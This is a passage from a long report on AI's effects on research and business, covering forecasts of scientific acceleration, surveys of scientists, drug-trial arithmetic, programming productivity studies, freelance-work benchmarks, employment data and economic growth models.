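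OpenAI has also begun to take advice on how to publish. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the October release drew on recommendations from an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and promises better citations and clearer writing next time. Calegari doubts that mathematicians can do much to influence trillion-dollar companies. He would rather mathematicians changed how they hire, publish and train students, which they do control.

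Some people want to translate all of mathematics into Lean as quickly as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) like the aim but warn that rushing would probably do lasting damage. The trouble with the finite simple groups suggests one reason. If AI writes definitions faster than people can check them, later proofs may rest on definitions that nobody has read.

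Theoretical computer science has moved fastest. STOC, one of its leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. In November the public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as at earlier editions, so the limit has not kept the numbers down. The videos may be more useful, since it is hard to explain a proof well without understanding it, though an author could rehearse a script.

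In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), Lance Fortnow describes a proposal by a group of professors in the same field to change hiring. Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and would test how well the candidate understands them. The limit would remove the reward for producing many papers. A candidate could still submit three brilliant proofs found by an AI, so the proposal depends on the test of understanding. That test would also favour candidates who had spent a year working out why someone else's AI-generated proof works, if committees were willing to count that as research.

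## What AI is doing in science, and what is expected next

A computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes, but nobody knows whether a new medicine works until patients have taken it. How much AI can speed up the rest of science therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a biophysicist by training, expects AI to speed up biology about tenfold. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he predicted that AI would compress the progress biologists would have made in the next 50 to 100 years into five to ten, which he called the "compressed 21st century". The five to ten years begin only once Nobel-level "powerful AI" exists. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that such AI could be only one or two years away, but could also be considerably further. If it arrived in 2027,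 the compressed century would end between 2032 and 2037.

Amodei argues that biology advances mainly through a few powerful methods, such as gene sequencing and CRISPR. Very few researchers invent these methods, and the same people often invent several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some methods could also have come much sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Millions of brilliant AI researchers might therefore find such methods ten times as often.

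Amodei imagines AI doing everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who run them, but he does not expect reasoning to replace the experiments. Shimabukuro (2026) stresses that his essay allows for delays from animal experiments, hardware design and clinical trials. Amodei is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, yet he is open to a thousand years' worth fitting into five or ten. He seems to worry more about the minimum time each step takes than about running out of discoveries.

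At an Anthropic event in June 2026, Amodei repeated the forecast but said that biology was not yet moving at this pace. He named three obstacles: models still need to improve, institutions and regulators will take time to adapt, and some delays in biology are unavoidable. This account comes from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Claude Science may eventually become an operating system for research*, a summary written by ChatGPT, so some details may be inaccurate.

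### Expectations of a Nobel-level discovery

Most of Amodei's staff share his optimism. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of the Anthropic employees who responded thought AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. They surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults in August, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff know more about where the technology is heading, but they also chose to work for a company that expects rapid progress.

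A Nobel-level discovery is a much lower bar than a compressed century, because one success would be enough. It is also hard to recognise at the time, since Nobel committees often wait decades before awarding a prize. In May 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, predicted that AI would help people make a Nobel-winning discovery within 12 months (AInauten News, *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*, 2026). AI had already done so in a loose sense. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to two developers of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. But AlphaFold was a tool that people built for a problem they had chosen, while the survey question was about AI making the discovery.

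### What scientists use AI for now

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, saving seven hours would let a scientist do about a fifth more work.

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has just over five left. Hall also points out that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

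About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Around 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data. These answers fit Amodei's account of which steps speed up and which do not. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study had not examined the quality of the extra hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

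Records of what scientists ask AI to do show a similar split between desk work and laboratory work. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions from August and September. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time but accounted for less than 12% of sessions. Writing takes up 16% but accounted for 32% of sessions in the ordinary Claude app. Relative to their numbers, chemists and medical researchers used Claude less than computer scientists, statisticians and mathematicians did. If all research work except gathering data became instant, research would go 3.5 times as fast.

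Anthropic also estimated how much AI could speed up each field. In its scenarios, current AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step would raise it at most 15- or 16-fold. By the weak-links arithmetic, a limit of 16 means that about 6% of the field's work is physical. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and a language model supplied most of the key measures, including the ratings of which tasks AI can do. Saving seven hours a week would produce far less than a doubling, so either scientists are not yet using AI for everything it can do or the scenario overrates AI.

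Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. In their survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which only 22% of American researchers thought AI would improve the quality of their own work.

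The evidence that AI speeds up desk work is much stronger than the evidence that it leads to more discoveries. A study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT, once the most cited on discoveries, reported large gains at a materials laboratory. MIT has since said it has "no confidence" in the data or the research, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

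### Designing experiments and running them

One of the better tests of AI in a laboratory science involved designing minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a target protein, as many medicines do. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how two Claude models designed minibinders for 15 targets. Claude chose where on each target to attach, ran specialist AI models that propose protein structures, refined the results over several rounds and picked the designs to test. Each session lasted one or two days. Staff approved access requests and fixed technical faults but gave no scientific guidance.

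Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 stuck to their targets, and Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. Its success rate was 23–35%, depending on the model and setup, compared with 10–15% in a typical project.

That comparison is rough because the typical rate comes from a public database of projects with other targets and methods, and because researchers had already studied most of the 15 targets heavily. The protein RBX1 allows a fairer comparison, since Adaptyv Bio had held a public competition for it. Claude's success rate was 40%, against 3.7% for the entrants, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning entry. On another protein, whose smooth surface offers little to hold onto, none of Claude's 90 designs was a confirmed success.

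Claude reduced the number of experiments needed, although the laboratory tests still took weeks. A team that wants ten working binders has to test about 80 designs if one in eight succeeds, but only 29 if the success rate is 35%. The best answer to the worry about growing backlogs is that a laboratory can make more discoveries without running more tests if AI gives it better things to test.

In Anthropic's second experiment, Claude analysed raw files from the two instruments chemists use to confirm the identity and purity of a compound they have made. It took under 25 minutes and measured the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement, although its records show only about two minutes of hands-on processing for each spectrum from one of the instruments. Most of the four days was evidently spent queueing,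 and software can remove that wait even if it is no better at chemistry than the chemists.

In both cases people or outside companies did the physical work. Robots could take over some of it, but James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories can do only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive, and robots that handle real materials raise safety problems that software does not.

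Meanwhile, AI keeps making it easier to propose ideas to test. At the June event, Anthropic's research software narrowed a library of about 2,200 compounds to four candidates for a rare disease in less than two hours. It then assessed 100 other rare diseases in under an hour and judged 32 of them worth screening. The demonstration included no laboratory tests of the compounds. One participant said the number of projects entering a research portfolio had risen by about 130% in two years, with no additional biologists. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls checking AI-generated ideas the biggest question that agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

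Some of those ideas will be correct but dull. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes letting Claude look for problems that suited its abilities. It found that certain exact calculations from physics also applied to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about. This supports Toby Ord's view that choosing questions is a separate skill from answering them, though here a few conversations with experts seem to have provided much of the guidance Claude needed in choosing them.

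### From a candidate to a medicine

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four for discovery and six for clinical trials, and AI cuts discovery to six months.

| Change | Discovery | Trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| Faster discovery | 6 months | 6 years | 6.5 years |
| Faster discovery, trials a third shorter | 6 months | 4 years | 4.5 years |
| Faster discovery, trials half as long | 6 months | 3 years | 3.5 years |

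Discovery becomes eight times faster, but the patient waits only 35% less. After that, any large gain has to come from the trials.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of evidence to tell a small benefit from chance. The statistics support him. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each of two groups is

n = 16 / d²

where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal variation between patients. If d is 0.25, the trial needs 256 patients in each group. If a better drug doubles d to 0.5, it needs only 64, and a hospital can recruit them far sooner.

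This rule does not apply to safety, because however well a drug works, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a side effect to be reasonably sure that it occurs in fewer than one patient in 1,000. Some benefits also take years to appear. A drug that prevents dementia has to be tested for as long as dementia takes to develop, unless a blood test or scan can reliably predict the outcome. The Covid vaccines passed their trials within months because they worked very well and infections were common, but Pfizer's main trial still enrolled more than 40,000 people.

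Better drug candidates could also fail less often. At the June event, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, suggested that AI might cut development from about 12 years to seven or eight and raise the chance of success from around 8% to 16%. He attributed roughly 40% of the time to slow information and operations, and the rest to biology. Removing that 40% would leave 7.2 years, so his projection assumes that AI eliminates nearly all the delay not caused by biology.

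The higher success rate might matter more than the shorter wait. At 8%, a company needs 12 or 13 programmes to produce one medicine, and at 16% it needs about six. If it starts the same number of programmes each year, it eventually produces twice as many medicines. Faster development alone makes each medicine available sooner but does not change how many arrive each year, unless the company uses the savings to start more programmes.

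Human trials have so far given only early hints about how often AI-designed drugs succeed. Xu, Ren and colleagues (*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, 2025) tested rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI had helped to find both the molecule and the protein it blocks. The phase 2a trial, an early test of safety and possible benefit, gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the margins of error overlap, and many drugs that look good in trials of this size fail in larger ones.

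Amodei's forecast also depends on more than shorter trials. If each generation of medicines takes ten years to develop, a century has room for ten generations, and each can build on how the last one worked in patients. At 3.5 years per generation, a decade has room for fewer than three. To fit a century of progress into a decade, biologists would have to find a faster way to learn most of what they now learn from patients. Amodei expects AI to help build animal, cell and computer models that predict much better what will happen in people. The main uncertainty in his forecast is probably whether such models are possible soon, and producing more candidate drugs will not resolve it.

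### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

AI may help individual scientists while making science as a whole less varied. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the research that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics and led to 22% less engagement between scientists.

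One likely reason is that AI works best where data is plentiful, so its users gather in the same well-studied areas. The comparison cannot prove this, because scientists who adopt new tools early may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Most of the papers also predate AI agents, which can work on many more subjects than earlier specialised tools.

Most of the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed said that AI gave them better access to other disciplines and made research in their field more ambitious, but about half said that it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Both can be true, because AI makes it easier to borrow a method from another field and also makes the obvious next experiment easier than a risky one. A 4.6% narrowing in the range of topics would be worth accepting for a large increase in speed, unless the lost topics include the unusual ones from which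 new fields grow.

### What each view expects, field by field

Unlike most laboratory sciences, weather forecasting has decades of records for training AI, and forecasters can check each prediction within days. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which in effect gives people in a storm's path an extra day to prepare. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, so adoption can be fast even in a cautious public agency, at least when the new forecast fits into the forecasters' existing routine.

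The table applies the general arguments for short timelines, long timelines and slow change to four kinds of science. The entries are inferences from those arguments, not published forecasts.

| Field | Time to check a result | If AGI is a few years away | If AGI is a decade or more away | If change is slow in any case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and computation | Minutes to days | AI soon does most of the research, including choosing questions | AI solves well-defined problems, and people choose them | People spend their time specifying and interpreting the work |
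| Weather | Days to weeks | Rapid gains until the data or the chaos of the atmosphere sets a limit | Much the same | Forecasts improve quickly, but their users adapt slowly |
| Proteins and chemistry | Days to weeks | AI runs large automated laboratories | Robots handle routine procedures, and people do the rest | The cost of equipment and new ways of working set the pace |
| Medicine | Years | Several times more progress, if trials can shrink | Better candidates, with most of the old delays | Hospitals and regulators set the pace |

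All three views expect better weather forecasts, so progress there will do little to settle the dispute. Laboratory work on proteins and chemicals is more informative. If AI can soon run new kinds of experiments with few people present, the case for long timelines will lose one of its main arguments, that physical skills are difficult for AI. If the robots work but few laboratories reorganise around them, Narayanan and Kapoor will have the better explanation.

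Some medical forecasts have deadlines that are hard to reconcile with the length of clinical trials. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a rapid scenario by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. The forced choice among scenarios may have inflated that figure, and research could speed up by 2030 without producing the cures. Regulators sometimes approve cancer drugs early on evidence that tumours shrink, but a drug that AI designed in 2027 would not reach patients until 2033 if it needed six years of trials.

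## What AI is doing in business, and what is expected next

Programming has become the deepest commercial use of AI and the one researchers have measured most closely. A software company can use AI without a regulator's approval, and it can often tell within minutes whether a new program runs. The gains are large when developers write code but much smaller by the time a product reaches customers.

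*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The average developer's monthly pull requests rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

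AI may not explain all of that. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the gain was 1.46-fold. This estimate may be too low, because better models may have helped everyone at once and the method would leave out that shared gain. They therefore put AI's effect between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, though they think these understate a gain that grows with use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output in nine months, while light users gained nothing. The gain from adopting AI was 44% in newer parts of the code and 12% in older parts, though the 12% figure is statistically uncertain.

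The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Developers later reversed more changes because there were more to reverse, but the share they reversed did not rise. Reversals are a weak test of quality because they reflect only the faults that somebody notices and chooses to fix that way.

Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar but smaller gap in open-source AI projects, where people typically reviewed AI-written changes 8 percentage points less often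 than other changes. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

The extra output was cheap. By April the company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main coding agent. That is $37 for each additional pull request if AI caused the whole increase, or about $61 if it caused only the 1.46-fold gain. Neither figure includes the cost of the time people spent on review.

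### The trial that found a slowdown

In the first half of 2025, by contrast, a METR trial found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks the developers had chosen from their own projects. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

METR (2026) then ran a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had also been in the first trial finished 18% sooner with AI, and new recruits finished 4% sooner, but both margins of error included no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, the kind that would have shown a large gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers had less reason to accept working without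 AI.

Other methods avoid this problem but rely on the kind of unreliable impressions that made the first trial necessary. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long seven staff members' tasks would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The author treats them as a loose upper limit, because people give AI the tasks it does best and might not have done some of them without it.

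The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how the agents of late 2026 affect programmers' speed, but the study that measured it is still the best evidence that programmers misjudge how fast they work.

### From code to products people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced what happens to the extra code. They matched more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI with similar developers from a year earlier, and compared output at each stage:

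| Stage | Output with all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Demirer and colleagues for their view that writing code was never the main obstacle. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, so more code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. In a simple case with one human stage and equal weights, unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. The real process has several stages, and AI now helps with some of the later ones, so this limit should rise as AI takes over more of them. Work by He and colleagues shows that happening with review.

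Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase. A growing share of apps had almost no users. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover them, and the data are not enough to tell which. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves, and a small tool may be worth having even if only ten employees use it.

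### Half a million lines in eleven days

Some projects involve people at far fewer stages. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the web, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised up to 64 copies of Claude as they translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000.

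Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. If so, people spent nearly 70 times fewer working days supervising the project than they would have spent programming it. The estimate is his own, and he works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun and gave him a model it had not yet released. However, in July the programmer Simon Willison found the Rust version running inside Anthropic's coding agent on ordinary users' computers (Willison, 2026).

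The task suited AI unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide what customers wanted. Its tests made more than a million checks and were written in a third language, so they worked on both the old version and the new. Sumner also had two other copies of Claude look for faults in each piece of code without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

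Even so, writing the code took less time than getting it to work. The writing took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and nothing worked at that point. Most of the remaining time went on fixing errors and failed tests. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed, mostly where a line looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Sumner's team has since fixed them.

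A company with old software and thorough tests could do something similar, but many old systems have few tests and nobody who remembers why they work as they do. Sumner also says he would never have attempted the rewrite without AI, so the project did not save three salaries, and its value would not show up in a count of jobs or wages.

### Tests built from paid work

AI's performance in programming may not predict how well it does other office work, so several groups have built tests from jobs that people were paid to do. For one of them, GDPval, OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations write tasks based on their work. Experts then compared AI's answers with a professional's without knowing which was which. In September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported that this had risen to about 71% by December.

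The Remote Labor Index is much harder than GDPval. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Together they took over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. An AI passes a project only if human evaluators think a client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. When the test came out, a month after GDPval, the best system passed 2.5% of the projects.

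| Model | Projects passed |
|---|---|
| Best system at launch, late 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The scores up to Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the last three scores from Anthropic's published comparisons. The sixteenfold rise in about a year is among the strongest evidence that AI's progress extends beyond mathematics and code. The score cannot keep growing at that rate because its maximum is 100%.

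Whether AI is cheaper than a freelancer depends on what it costs to run as well as its pass rate. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full budget every time, its 15.8% pass rate would put the cost of each acceptable result at about $950, well above the freelancers' average price of $580. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's pass rate, the cost would be about $360. AI may therefore have become cheaper than freelancers between those two models, although the projects it passes may be mostly the less valuable ones.

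The client would also have to pick out the good results. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, which approved 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted only 8.3%. Even if the judge had approved every acceptable project, more than half of those it approved would have been bad. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed, which could be seen only by opening the 3D model.

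The index also casts doubt on extending METR's time horizons to other jobs. In software, AI fails more often as tasks get longer, but on these projects its success rate was no lower when the work had taken a professional longer. Models that could produce digital art in minutes, where a professional would need hours, failed to transcribe a short piece of music.

AI scores higher on tests with tidier tasks. The best score on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* is 75.5%, on multi-hour tasks from investment banking, law and consulting. Brand and Burnham (2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*) expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but they agree with Erdil that a high score would not mean AI could do the whole job. When Epoch AI tested the leading models on its own staff's work, which requires a model to find the context for itself, they met 65% of the grading criteria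 on average, so a person would still have to find and finish what was missing (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

### Adoption, productivity and young workers

The number of firms counted as using AI depends heavily on the survey question. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, about 9% of firms reported using AI in autumn 2025. The figure rose to around 17% once the bureau asked about any business use, not only use in producing goods and services. Neither figure measures how much of a firm's work involves AI. The share of work tasks that people do with AI's help is a better measure, and Todd put it at 5.7% at the end of 2025.

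That share explains why official statistics show so little effect from AI. If AI makes 5.7% of work go one and a half times as fast, output per hour across the economy rises about 2%. If it made that work instant, the rise would be only 6%. American output per hour grew about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but the quarterly figures swing widely. In 2025, output per hour fell in the first quarter and grew at an annual rate of nearly 5% in the third. A 2% gain spread over several years would be very hard to detect among such swings.

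Economists can learn more from employment figures, because they can compare occupations that AI affects with others. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University made this comparison using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

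One explanation is that AI replaces what beginners learn from books more easily than what experienced people learn on the job. But the decline began when AI could do very little of a programmer's work, and it coincided with higher interest rates and cuts after the pandemic hiring boom. The Stanford team allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, which rules out the simplest version of this objection, but firms under pressure may still have stopped hiring junior programmers first.

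Other researchers have found almost no effect on workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption to the American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. These findings can still be consistent with the Stanford result. If young people in exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment changes total employment by less than 0.3%.

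Studies of programmers do not show clearly whether beginners have the most to lose from AI. In three company experiments with early autocomplete tools, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found that developers completed 26% more tasks and that the less experienced gained most. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that, in public code, the gains went to experienced developers. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between levels of engineer. Even if a tool helps beginners most, a firm may hire fewer of them if it needs only a fixed amount of beginners' work.

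All the employment studies predate the agents of 2026. Freelance work adjusts sooner than employment because clients can change what they buy with each project. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. So far, AI is creating some paid work for freelancers as well as competing with them, although both companies have an interest in that conclusion.

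### Growth forecasts and the models behind them

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, made the best-known low forecast that year. He used a standard result in economics, by which the gain in productivity is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on those tasks. His numbers were:

1. AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value.
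2. Within ten years, it would be profitable to use AI for about 23% of those, which makes 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of an affected task. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
4. The gain is 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66% over the whole decade.

That is less than 0.07% a year. The estimates of savings came from experiments with chatbots and early coding tools, so they are too low for today's agents. But correcting only those estimates would not change the forecast much. Even if AI did all of the affected tasks at no cost, the gain would be under 5% over ten years, because the other 95% of tasks would cost as much as before.

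Middle estimates mostly assume that AI affects more tasks. If AI could help with 60% of tasks and using it were profitable for 80% of those, it would affect 48% of the economy. With Acemoglu's saving of 14.4%, productivity would rise by about 7% over the decade, or 0.7% a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached a median of 0.68 percentage points a year by putting other researchers' figures into the same formula. An extra 0.7 percentage points a year would raise American productivity growth by nearly half, a large gain by the standards of past technologies.

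The formula counts only what AI saves on existing tasks. It leaves out new products and faster discovery, the source of the acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. It also assumes that people keep doing most of the work.

Forecasts of growth in the tens of percent drop that assumption. Today, an economy that doubles its machines without adding workers raises its output by only about a third, because the new machines have too few people to run them. If AI and robots could do nearly every job, a country could build its workforce as well as its machines, and doubling both would double output. The growth rate would then be

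g = s × (Y/K) − d

where s is the share of output that the economy invests, Y/K is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. If a dollar of machines produced a dollar of output a year, a tenth of them wore out and the economy invested a quarter of its output, it would grow 15% a year. Investing 40% would bring 30%.

These rates depend on machines that pay for themselves within about a year, but a dollar of today's capital produces only roughly 30 cents of output a year. Limited land, minerals and electricity could also hold growth back. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed such arguments in 2023 and found it plausible that AI able to replace most labour would make growth about ten times faster, but they thought high confidence in this was unwarranted.

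The forecasts therefore differ because of their assumptions about how much work, including physical work, will still need a person. Acemoglu assumes that nearly all of it will in the decade after 2024, while the fastest forecasts assume that almost none will. Better measurements of how quickly AI does its present tasks will not settle this disagreement, which is about the tasks it does not yet do.

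### What to expect by 2030

Few of the people in this dispute have made detailed business forecasts for 2030, but their arguments imply roughly the following.

| | Firms | Wages | Competition | Figure to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within a few years | Small teams direct AI that does most desk work | Pay for desk work falls towards the cost of running AI; skilled manual pay holds up | New firms undercut old ones, and owners of chips and leading models gain power | Payroll employment in exposed occupations, at all ages |
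| AGI a decade or more away | Employees supervise agents and firms hire fewer beginners | Experienced staff gain, while starting pay weakens | Fierce in software, milder elsewhere | A Remote Labor Index score that stalls well below 100% |
| Slow change in any case | Mostly the same firms, with a few departments reorganised | Pay follows ordinary productivity growth | Firms built around AI gain ground over many years | Software releases that still lag far behind code |

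The prediction about wages in the top row follows from the cost of a freelance project. A client who can get an acceptable result from AI for $360 has little reason to pay a person $580. If AI succeeded nine times in ten on a budget of $150 per attempt, an acceptable result would cost about $167, and a freelancer could charge no more than that. Pay might rise instead for work that AI cannot do, because cheap design and code would increase the demand for people who can check them or install what they describe.

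Making software cheaper to rewrite should also increase competition between suppliers. Many companies stay with an old supplier because moving would take years, and Sumner notes that until very recently even the choice of programming language was practically permanent. If moving took weeks, suppliers could not charge existing customers as much. New suppliers may still struggle to get customers' attention, though. Demirer and colleagues cite a study which found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while the books' average quality fell.

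A rapid change would probably appear in payroll records before productivity statistics, because payroll records come out monthly and cover particular occupations. Jobs also disappear in recessions, so falling employment alone would not show that AI was the cause. AI would be the likely cause if employment fell in occupations exposed to it while the industries employing those workers produced more, but weak demand would be the better explanation if output fell too.

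Official productivity figures will eventually show which growth forecast is right, but how soon depends on the size of the gain. Growth of 15% a year would be unmistakable within a few quarters. An extra 0.7% would take several years to distinguish from the usual swings, and a gain of Acemoglu's size would never stand out from them.
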